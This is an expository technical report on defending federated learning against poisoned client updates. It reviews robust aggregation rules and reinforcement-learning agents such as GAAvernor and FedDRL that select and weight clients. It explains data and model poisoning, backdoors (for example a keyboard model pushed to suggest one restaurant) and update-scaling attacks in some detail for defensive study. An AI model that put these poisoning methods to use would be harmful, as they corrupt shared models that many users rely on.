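# Reinforcement Learning for Selecting Trustworthy Clients and Setting Aggregation Weights in Federated Learning

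## Why can one participant damage a shared model, and what could a learning agent do about it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server. The server merges the copies into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since people's photos and typed messages are often too private to collect. By the time Cao, Fang and colleagues published *FLTrust* (2020), Google was using federated learning for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies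 for drug discovery.

Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so the server cannot check it. A client can train on false labels, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers, and the server receives only a list of parameters. Researchers first used fixed formulas to discard suspicious contributions or reduce their influence. More recent work puts a reinforcement learning agent on the server. The agent learns by trial and error which clients' models to include in each merge and how much weight to give them.

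### One round, and what a single client can do to it

At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current global model. Each client trains it further on its own examples and returns the result. Then comes the merging, or aggregation (some authors write "fusion"). The standard rule, which McMahan and colleagues named Federated Averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted average:

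$$w_{\text{global}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the model from client $i$, $n_i$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total. The fractions $n_i/n$ are the aggregation weights, which are never negative and sum to one. This choice is sensible because it makes every example count equally, as it would if all the data were in one place, but it ignores the quality of the examples. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they set aside.

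A client can equally well send its update, meaning the difference between its trained model and the global model it started from. The arithmetic comes out the same, and updates make for a simpler example. Suppose five clients hold 200 examples each, so that each has a weight of 0.2, and follow a single parameter out of perhaps a million. Training at four honest clients moves it by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth client is honest too and sends 1.0, the global parameter moves by 1.0. If the fifth client flips the sign and sends −1.0, the parameter moves by 0.6, so training slows down but still heads the right way. Now let it send −19:

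$$0.2 \times (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 - 19) = -3$$

The attacker chose −3 as the average it wanted, then calculated what to send. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the weights are fixed and none of them is zero, one client that knows what the others send can make the weighted average equal any vector. Having a small share of the data does little to prevent this. With 1% of the examples instead of 20%, the attacker would have to send −399 to get the same average, and the formula doesn't limit the values a client can send.

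Late in training, the attacker does not need to know what the other clients send, because honest updates have shrunk towards zero by then. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) studies an attack that exploits this. The malicious client trains the model it wants everyone to have, subtracts the current global model from it, and multiplies the difference by the inverse of its own weight (by five, in the example). Averaging then brings the global model close to the attacker's. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes FedAvg as vulnerable to deceitful updates and outliers, ten years after the method appeared.

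A client with a poor model can cause a milder version of the same problem without any malice. *FedDRL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client that holds 20% of the data but whose model is only 53% accurate. FedAvg still gives it a weight of 0.2. Those two numbers aren't enough to work out how much accuracy the merged model loses, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging accuracies. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, but got one better than either original when the two had started from the same parameters. The server therefore has to build the merged model and test it to find out how a given set of weights performs.

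### Kinds of poisoning

Clients can corrupt, or poison, the global model by falsifying either their training data or the updates they send. In data poisoning, the client trains properly on falsified examples. The usual test case is label flipping. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) relabels class $c$ out of $C$ classes as $C - c - 1$, so that among ten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 an 8. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself by reversing every sign, adding random noise or scaling it up. Cao and colleagues point out that a defence against model poisoning in principle also covers data poisoning, because training on false data also produces a false update.

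Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack makes the global model worse overall. A targeted attack, or backdoor, leaves it working normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. Sun and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that takes certain green cars for birds, and a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Terminology varies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, while Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, count only untargeted attacks as poisoning. A defence that relies on test scores can detect an untargeted attack from the fall in accuracy, but it can miss a backdoor because the model may still get its usual score on an ordinary test.

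Most of this literature assumes that a malicious client, also called Byzantine, may send anything to the server, alone or in coordination with others, and may know the server's aggregation rule. The client may be a hijacked device or a fake one that the attacker has enrolled. Papers usually limit how many clients are malicious. *FedAA* (2024), which applies a reinforcement learning agent to aggregation, gives a malicious share below one half as typical.

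NIST considers poisoning hard to mount in the real world. The incidents it documents (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal) involved systems that kept learning from what users submitted, not federated ones. It also reports that untargeted attacks on federated models usually need a large percentage of the clients. The proof that one client is enough, by contrast, assumes a server that accepts numbers of any size. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, backdoors also weakened once the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of the clients.

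### Fixed rules that limit outliers

The simplest repair is to replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. In the example the values are −19, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a set fraction of each parameter's values at both ends and averages the rest. With one value dropped at each end, the result is about 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives error bounds for both methods. The median needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean needs a trimming fraction at least as large as the malicious share, so whoever sets it has to guess that share in advance. The analysis also assumes that every machine's data come from the same distribution.

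Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. It then uses the update with the lowest score as the global update and discards the rest. With five clients and $f = 1$, each score depends on the two nearest neighbours. The score is 0.01 for an update of 1.0 and about 796 for the update of −19, so Krum selects an update of 1.0. The rule requires $2f + 2 < n$ and a value for $f$. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from a single distribution, with a spread that is small relative to the update itself.

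Norm clipping leaves the average in place and restricts its inputs. The server measures the length (norm) of each update $\Delta_i$ and shrinks any that exceeds a threshold $M$:

$$\Delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\| / M)}$$

With $M = 2$, the −19 becomes −2 and the average is 0.4, which is less than it should be but has the right sign. Clipping works only if harmful updates have to be large to do harm and somebody finds a good $M$. Sun and colleagues tested it on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients' updates mostly had lengths below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on other digits, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it.

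### When honest clients do not resemble each other

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum rely on honest clients' updates clustering together and attackers' updates standing apart. But real clients' data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from client to client. For example, one phone's owner might photograph dogs while another photographs receipts. Honest training on such data produces updates that point in different directions, so an honest client with unusual data looks much like an attacker.

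Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show the problem with a simple example. An odd number of clients each hold a single number, alternately +1 and −1. With eleven clients, six have one sign and five have the other, so the true mean is close to zero. But the median and Krum both return +1 or −1, which leaves out nearly half the clients even though none of them attacked.

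They then measured the effect on handwritten-digit recognition, using data in which some digits were far more common than others. The first two columns below are test accuracies with 20 clients and no attacker. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 25 clients, five of them malicious.

| Rule | Clients' data alike, no attack | Clients' data different, no attack | Clients' data different, five attackers |
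|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 64.27% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 91.53% |

Once the clients' data differed, Krum and the median did worse than the plain average, with or without attackers. Without an attack, these two rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. In the attack shown in the last column, all five malicious clients copy one honest client. No filter can catch them because they send a genuine update, but the copied client now counts six times. When the clients' data were alike, every rule stayed above 90% under the same attack.

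Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from a running estimate of the average. It performs well in the table, but *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that it can give biased results when clients differ strongly and a substantial fraction of the updates are outliers. Another approach is to blend updates before applying a robust rule, so that the honest ones differ less. Karimireddy and colleagues do this by averaging clients' updates in small random groups, and *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, includes a blending step for the same reason. The drawback is that one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole group.

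Test scores do not reliably separate honest clients from harmful ones either. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared clients that hold rare but correct data with clients that hold wrong labels. The global model has a high loss (a measure of its error) on the rare data because it has seen too few examples, and on the mislabelled data because the labels are wrong. Either group can have the higher loss, depending on how rare the data are and how many labels are wrong, and in theory the two groups' losses can overlap completely. A rule that penalises high loss will therefore exclude some honest clients. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), these are likely to be people from minority groups, whose data are statistically rare.

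Although an unusual update may only reflect rare data, updates that are very similar to each other can be a sign of collusion. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) observe in *PRODIGY* that colluding attackers often resemble each other more closely than honest clients do, and their rule penalizes updates that are too similar.

### A small clean dataset as a reference point

Cao and colleagues trace the weakness of the earlier rules to a missing root of trust. If any client might be malicious, comparing clients with each other gives the server nothing firm to stand on. In FLTrust the server therefore collects a small dataset of its own, about 100 examples that it knows to be clean, and in each round trains on them just as a client would. That yields a reference update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ gets a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero where the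 cosine is negative. The server then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that size gives no advantage, and averages them in proportion to their trust scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i, \qquad TS_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

In the five-client example, FLTrust gives the update of −19 a score of zero, which excludes it, because it points in the opposite direction from any sensible reference. On handwritten digits distributed similarly across the clients, FLTrust had an error rate of 4% under every attack Cao and colleagues tried, the same as FedAvg with no attack. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%.

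FLTrust works without an honest majority, but it needs clean reference data that resemble the clients' combined data. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the two datasets do not differ too much, though their proof assumes that they do not differ at all. An honest client whose data make its update point away from the reference still gets a low or zero score, so FLTrust reduces the problem with unusual clients but does not eliminate it.

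### What a learning agent could add

Each of these rules reduces a client to one or two quantities and applies a fixed formula. Yet the same distance or loss can mean an attack in one round and rare data in another. A server could in principle combine several signals, try different weights, observe the effect on the global model and adjust. Nobody can supply the correct weights for a round, so the server can learn only from how well its choices worked, which is the kind of problem reinforcement learning addresses.

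In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. On a federated server, the state might be the test scores of the clients' models, the action might be a set of aggregation weights, and the reward might be the merged model's accuracy on a server validation set (a small labelled dataset that the server keeps for testing). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

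The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It maximises the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that admitting a certain client raises accuracy by 2 points this round and lowers it by 3 points in each of the next two. With $\gamma = 0$, only the current round counts, so admitting the client is worth +2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth $2 - 2.7 - 2.43 = -3.13$, and the agent should learn to keep that client out. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks with this kind of delayed harm, which add a steady bias that is too small to notice in any one round but eventually wrecks the model.

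Many agents consist of two networks: an actor, which holds the policy and produces actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from a given state. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. This comparison is a steadier guide than the raw reward, which may be high only because the round was easy.

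An agent that gives every client some positive weight still computes a linear combination, so a client that can predict its own weight can still steer the result. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server can prevent this by setting the malicious client's weight to zero, if it can identify that client. The agent's value therefore depends on how well its observations distinguish malicious clients from unusual ones, and on whether its reward reflects the damage. If the reward is a score on the server's own data, the agent also relies on FLTrust's assumption that those data are clean and representative. Training also takes a lot of computation because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the server has to compute a merged model repeatedly to learn the effects of its choices.

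Federated reinforcement learning is a different subject with a similar name. Its clients train agents, for instance robots that each practise in their own building, and the server merges those agents into a shared one. In the systems this report covers, the clients may be training any kind of model, such as an image classifier, and the only agent sits on the server and decides about aggregation. The literature does not always distinguish the two. For example, Chen and colleagues review earlier work on choosing clients with an agent under the heading "Federated Reinforcement Learning".

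## How does choosing clients and weights become a reinforcement learning problem?

The usual framework for an aggregation agent is a Markov decision process. It combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor introduced earlier with the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In federated learning, each communication round is one step. The clients' models form the state, the agent chooses how to merge them, and the server tests the merged model to calculate the reward. The clients' next models then form the next state.

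Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian’s GAAvernor*, presented an early version of this formulation at the USENIX Security conference. GAA stands for Gradient Aggregation Agent, and Justinian was a Byzantine emperor. The clients in this system send gradients, which show how the loss changes with each parameter, and the server moves the global model a small step against their weighted average. The state consists of all the clients' gradients, the parameters of the global model, and the model's loss on a small test set $B$. The action is a list of aggregation weights. The reward is the fall in loss over the round:

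$$r_t = L_B(w_t) - L_B(w_{t+1})$$

$w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, and $L_B$ is its loss on $B$. If the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and then rises to 0.77, the rewards are 0.06 and −0.03. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the total fall in loss (0.03 here), so the agent gains nothing from an improvement that later rounds undo.

Pan and colleagues call $B$ a quasi-validation set because its examples may come from a source similar to that of the clients' data, rather than the same source. In their experiment with restaurant reviews, the clients held reviews from ten US states, and the server's set came from southern California, outside those states. The server used fewer than ten examples.

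"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. That would hold if the state included everything relevant, such as the clients' data and which clients are malicious, but the server can't observe those things. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) therefore treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer each client's honesty from indirect signs over many rounds. A simpler remedy is to give the agent some memory, as GAAvernor does by feeding each round's weights back in as an input for the next round.

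### Choosing a subset or setting the weights

An agent that screens clients includes or excludes each one, so with $n$ clients it has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets to choose from. That makes 1,023 subsets for 10 clients and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100. With 100 clients, the agent can try only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so it has to judge each client separately and combine the results.

Wang, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Federated Learning on Non-IID Data with Reinforcement Learning*, took an early step in this direction with FAVOR, a system that chooses which devices take part in each round. It aims to offset the bias that non-IID data introduce and to speed up training, not to keep out attackers. According to *FedAA*, FAVOR's actions are the clients' ID numbers from 1 to $N$, so the agent needs 100 outputs for 100 clients instead of one for every subset.

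The agent in *FedStrategist* (2025) has an even shorter list of actions. It chooses among fixed aggregation rules, including FedAvg, the median and Krum, based on how similar and how spread out the round's updates are.

An agent that sets weights has infinitely many actions, namely every list of non-negative numbers that sums to one. Rounding the weights to steps of 0.01 would make the list finite, but 100 clients would still leave about $4.5 \times 10^{58}$ possibilities. Such agents instead output the numbers directly, usually through a softmax function. The network gives each client a score $z_i$, which can be any number, and the softmax converts the scores into weights:

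$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights sum to one automatically, but no client gets a weight of exactly zero, because $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite $z$. In the earlier example, four honest clients are joined by an attacker that sends −19. If the agent gives each honest client a score of 2 and the attacker a score of −3, the attacker's weight is only 0.0017. An attacker that knows this can still lower the average to −3 by sending about −2,400 instead of −19.

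To exclude a client completely, the server needs a mask or a threshold. A mask leaves the client out of the softmax altogether, which amounts to a score of minus infinity. A threshold sets every weight below some cutoff to zero and rescales the rest. The cutoff has to suit the number of clients. With 200 clients, equal weights are 0.005 each, so a cutoff of 0.01 would throw everybody out. *FedAA* applies a mask before its agent acts, and FedDRL, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a separate agent for screening. (An unrelated method by Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) is also called FedDRL. It learns weights for non-IID data and does not deal with attackers.)

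### Which algorithm suits which action

Four algorithms recur in this literature. In the formulas below, $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent's policy network has parameters $\phi$, and the network that estimates future rewards has parameters $\theta$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each parameter update, and $\nabla$ denotes a gradient.

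**Deep Q-learning** works for a short list of actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a network, known as a deep Q-network or DQN, on video games with 4 to 18 possible moves. The network has one output per action. Each output, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, estimates the discounted return from taking action $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. After each step, the algorithm computes a target $y$ and moves the estimate towards it:

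$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta'), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Here $a'$ runs over the actions available in the next state, and $\theta'$ is an older copy of the parameters, used to keep the target from shifting with every adjustment. Suppose the network's estimate for "admit client 3" is 0.10. The server admits the client, the reward is 0.02, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065$, so the update lowers the estimate from 0.10 toward 0.065.

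The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, since otherwise it would never learn that a client it had rated poorly was useful. It also stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues found that this lets the agent learn from each step several times and reduces the instability caused by training on consecutive steps, which resemble each other.

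**Advantage actor-critic (A2C)** suits screening because its policy network, the actor, outputs probabilities. The actor can give each client its own probability of admission, so 100 clients need 100 outputs. After $k$ steps, the algorithm compares what happened with the prediction of the critic, $V(s;\theta)$:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k};\theta), \qquad A_t = R_t - V(s_t;\theta)$$

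$R_t$ is the return as far as anyone can tell after $k$ steps: the rewards received, plus the critic's estimate of the rest. $A_t$ is the advantage. The updates are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, A_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \phi), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \big(R_t - V(s_t;\theta)\big)^2$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\phi)$ is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took, and the second update treats $R_t$ as a constant. If the critic predicted 0.05 and $R_t$ turns out to be 0.08, the advantage is 0.03 and the actor becomes more likely to choose that subset again. (Chen and colleagues print a plus sign in the critic's update, but that would make its errors grow.) The whole subset shares the credit. If the agent drops clients 2 and 5 and accuracy rises, both exclusions become more likely, even if only client 5 was malicious, and it takes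 further trials with other combinations to separate the two.

Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) found that running several copies of an agent in parallel stabilised training (*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A2C derives from their method, but its copies update synchronously (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research*, 2020).

**Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG)** handles continuous actions such as weights. Deep Q-learning has to find the action with the highest value at every step, which is easy for 18 moves but amounts to a separate optimisation problem when the actions are continuous. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, avoid the search by training an actor $\mu(s;\phi)$ that outputs one specific action. The critic $Q(s,a;\theta)$ takes both the state and the action as inputs and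 learns as in deep Q-learning, except that the actor supplies the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \mu(s';\phi'); \theta'\big)$$

The actor then follows the critic uphill:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a;\theta)\big|_{a=\mu(s;\phi)}\, \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s;\phi)$$

The first gradient shows how the predicted return would change if, for example, client 3 had slightly more weight, and the second shows how to change the actor's parameters to produce that weight. The copies $\theta'$ and $\phi'$ follow the current networks slowly, by the rule $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$ with a small $\tau$ (and likewise for $\phi'$). Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many tasks without these copies. The actor always chooses the same action in the same state, so the algorithm adds random noise to its actions to explore. The server then needs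 to rescale the noisy weights so that they still sum to one.

**Twin delayed DDPG (TD3)** corrects a bias in DDPG's critic. The actor looks for actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only by mistake. Suppose ten sets of weights are equally good, but the critic overrates some and underrates others. The actor drifts towards the most overrated set, and its inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, train two critics, with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and use the lower estimate:

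$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q\big(s', \mu(s';\phi') + \epsilon;\ \theta'_j\big)$$

An action now gets a high target only if both critics give it a high value. The target may be too low, but underestimates do less harm than overestimates, because the actor avoids undervalued actions and their errors don't spread. The term $\epsilon$ is a small random number within fixed limits, which keeps the actor from exploiting a narrow peak in the estimates. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, once for every two critic updates in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, so that the estimates can settle first.

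The second critic's benefit depends on the task. Removing it cut the average score from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot, but raised the score slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, on a simulated running "half-cheetah". The second critic also cannot correct a faulty reward. If the server's test set lacks a certain kind of example, both critics learn from the same misleading scores.

### Three ways of gathering experience

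These algorithms need many training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues trained for a million steps per task, and the Atari agents trained on 10 million frames. A federated server typically waits 1 to 10 minutes for its clients' responses, according to *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023). At that pace, a million rounds would take 2 to 19 years. An aggregation agent may need far fewer steps than a simulated robot, but its designers still have to decide how to obtain them.

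The most direct way to train the agent is on real federated learning rounds. *FedAA* does this with DDPG, storing one step per round in a replay buffer and reusing old steps in later updates. GAAvernor does it too, updating its policy every five rounds. The rewards reflect the real effects of the agent's choices, including harm that appears only several rounds later. But the agent starts untrained and explores on the live model, so clients receive models affected by its mistakes and continue training from them.

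A server can train its agent more in each round by holding the clients' models fixed and merging them repeatedly with different weights. It tests every trial version on its own data and sends out only the final one. Chen and colleagues train FedDRL's agents this way in every round, with several copies running in parallel. No client has to wait for a trial or receive a bad one. But no client trains between trials, so the trials don't show how the agent's choice affects later rounds. If a client's model helps now and does harm later, as in the earlier example, the trials capture only the gain, whatever the discount factor.

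If the agent considers only the current round, the task is close to an ordinary search for the weights that score best on a test set. With ten clients, the server could test all 1,023 non-empty subsets. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) learns weights without an agent, by alternating between optimising them and optimising the model. It is therefore doubtful whether training within one round needs reinforcement learning.

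The remaining option is to train the policy in a simulated federation. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* trains a defence against attacks drawn at random from a pool, some fixed and some learned by reinforcement learning. The server then keeps adjusting the policy in the real federation during the minutes it spends waiting for clients. The Stackelberg game in the title is one in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it, as an attacker might respond to a known defence.

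In simulation, the agent can make its early mistakes without doing damage and still see harm that appears later. However, the simulated clients need to resemble the real ones, and the server cannot look at real clients' data to check. The computation needed for training can also grow quickly. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) proves that its training method gets within $\varepsilon$ of a kind of equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, each using a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound on total samples by 64.

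### GAAvernor against a malicious majority

GAAvernor uses none of the four algorithms. Its policy is a small network with a softmax output, and the server trains it by gradient descent on the loss over five rounds, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can do this without a critic because it knows exactly how the weights enter the global model. If client $i$ sends gradient $g_i$ and the server's step size is $\lambda$, then for a single round

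$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \lambda \sum_i a_i g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L_B(w_{t+1})}{\partial a_i} = -\lambda\; g_i \cdot \nabla L_B(w_{t+1})$$

Giving a client more weight lowers the test loss if the client's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient on the quasi-validation set. FLTrust makes much the same comparison when it computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and a reference update. GAAvernor also keeps a memory of earlier weights and takes several rounds into account.

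Pan and colleagues tested GAAvernor on handwritten digits, photographs of objects, restaurant reviews and descriptions of medical treatments, with 10 clients for the reviews and 50 for the other tasks. The malicious clients sent almost identical gradients in which every entry was close to 0.5. When 20% of the clients were malicious, GAAvernor and the fixed robust rules that finished training all worked well. At 50%, the fixed rules failed. Krum and the geometric median (a version of the median for whole vectors) produce a result near where gradients cluster, and the malicious half of the clients formed a tight cluster. On the restaurant reviews, these rules did no better than guessing, while GAAvernor reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% without an attack. The results were similar with 70% malicious clients, and they report some cases in which GAAvernor withstood 90%.

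Low weights also identified the attackers. On the digits, where 35 of 50 clients were malicious, 99.9% of the 35 clients with the lowest weights were malicious. Ranking clients by their distance from the others got 57.1% right.

Some of the attacks targeted the learning process. In one, 70% of the clients behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds to earn trust and then began to attack. In another, compromised clients switched at random between honest and malicious behaviour. GAAvernor reached about 90% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.4% without an attack, and its accuracy did not drop when the clients stopped pretending to be honest. In a harder test, the attackers behaved in similar ways and also knew where the quasi-validation examples came from. Accuracy was then about 82% on the reviews but 65% on the medical data, compared with 73.1% on the medical data without an attack. Pan and colleagues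 concede that an attacker who knew the exact examples could craft gradients that always reduced the loss on them, and so win the agent's full trust.

Two assumptions make these results less surprising than they look. First, Pan and colleagues assume that at least one client is always honest, and suggest that the server can guarantee this by running its own client. If the share of malicious clients fluctuates, their analysis has the agent put all its weight on that one client, which turns federated learning into training on a single machine. Second, they assume that every client's data come from the same distribution, so one honest client is enough to learn the whole task, only more slowly. With non-IID data, the same strategy would produce a model that had learned only from that client's data. The reviews and medical records differed somewhat from state to state, but for the digits and photographs,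 every client had a copy of the same training set.

The main attack was also fairly mild. Its gradients had a fixed size, so the tiny weight the softmax still gave them did little harm. The experiment does not show what would happen if attackers multiplied their gradients by a thousand to compensate. Even so, one run on the digits was unstable. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, which were almost the same for malicious and honest gradients on that task. They warn that attacks on selected examples could weaken the defence for the same reason, since such attacks barely affect overall accuracy.

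## How does FedDRL screen clients first and weigh them second?

FedDRL uses two agents. The first picks the clients whose models the server will merge, and the second sets those clients' weights. FedDRL can therefore leave a client out altogether, whereas GAAvernor's softmax gives every client a nonzero weight. Chen and colleagues posted the FedDRL paper in July 2023, last revised it in March 2024, and published it in the journal *Computing and Informatics* that year.

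In each round, the server first tests the clients' models on a reserved dataset. It then trains the first agent, which uses A2C, on trial merges of different subsets of these models. Once the agent chooses a subset, the server trains the second agent, which uses TD3, on trial weights for the clients in that subset. With ten clients, the first agent might drop clients 1 and 6, and the second would divide the weight among the other eight.

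### Choosing who takes part

The 2024 revision describes how the first agent trains but leaves out its state and action. The 2023 version defines both. There, Chen and colleagues build the state from the parameters of the currently selected models, the accuracy of each, and the accuracy of the global model that results from merging them. The action is a list with a 1 for every client the agent admits and a 0 for every client it leaves out:

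$$A = (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

This state contains entire neural networks, and its length changes with the number of clients the agent selects. The actor and critic are ordinary six-layer networks that need a fixed number of inputs, and the paper doesn't explain how the server fits the state to them. An agent that used only the accuracies would be much simpler, and none of the experiments test whether adding the parameters helps.

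The reward compares the selected subset with a merge of all the clients. If $k$ is the number of selected clients, $\text{Acc}_{\text{sel}}$ the accuracy of their merged model and $\text{Acc}_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy with everyone included, then

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{sel}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{all}}) + \beta k & \text{if } \text{Acc}_{\text{sel}} > \text{Acc}_{\text{all}} \\ \alpha\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{sel}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{all}}) & \text{if } \text{Acc}_{\text{sel}} < \text{Acc}_{\text{all}} \end{cases}$$

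The term $\beta k$ adds a bonus for each admitted client. Without it, the agent might keep only a few of the best models and discard honest clients whose data the global model needs. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues set the factor for accuracy ($\alpha$) to 100 and the factor for the number of credible clients ($\beta$) to 10. They give these values for their experiment on training speed and don't say whether they used them elsewhere.

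The balance between the two factors depends on units that the paper doesn't specify. Suppose that two of ten clients are malicious, and that the merged model has an accuracy of 0.40 with all ten clients, 0.62 without one attacker and 0.70 without both. If accuracy enters the formula as a fraction, as in the paper's results, dropping both attackers earns

$$100 \times (0.70 - 0.40) + 10 \times 8 = 110$$

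while dropping only one earns

$$100 \times (0.62 - 0.40) + 10 \times 9 = 112$$

With these factors, excluding another client increases the agent's reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The agent would do better to keep an attacker whose exclusion gains less than that. If the reward uses accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction, the threshold falls to 0.1 points, and the bonus does little more than decide between selections with nearly equal accuracy. FedDRL's results suggest that its agent did exclude the attackers, so either accuracy was expressed as a percentage or excluding them raised it by a lot.

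In rounds without an attacker, an agent that admits every client gets exactly the baseline accuracy, and the formula doesn't cover ties. If a tie earns no bonus, admitting all ten honest clients would earn zero, while dropping one for an accuracy gain of 0.002 would earn 0.2 plus a bonus of 90. The agent would then have a strong incentive to exclude at least one client in every round, even when all of them are honest.

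The parallel copies of the A2C agent share what they learn through a central node, which repeatedly averages their parameters with equal weights and sends the result back. This resembles federated learning, but the averaging is safe here because every copy runs on the server.

### Dividing the weight

The second agent has a more compact state. For $k$ admitted clients, it consists of their numbers of training examples, the accuracies of their models, and the accuracy of the global model under the agent's latest weights:

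$$s = (n_1, \dots, n_k,\ \text{acc}_1, \dots, \text{acc}_k,\ \text{acc}_{\text{global}})$$

The server measures the accuracies itself, but it relies on the clients to report their numbers of examples. The second agent's action is a list of $k$ weights that sum to one, each strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't exclude any client. If the first agent admits an attacker, the second can only reduce the attacker's weight.

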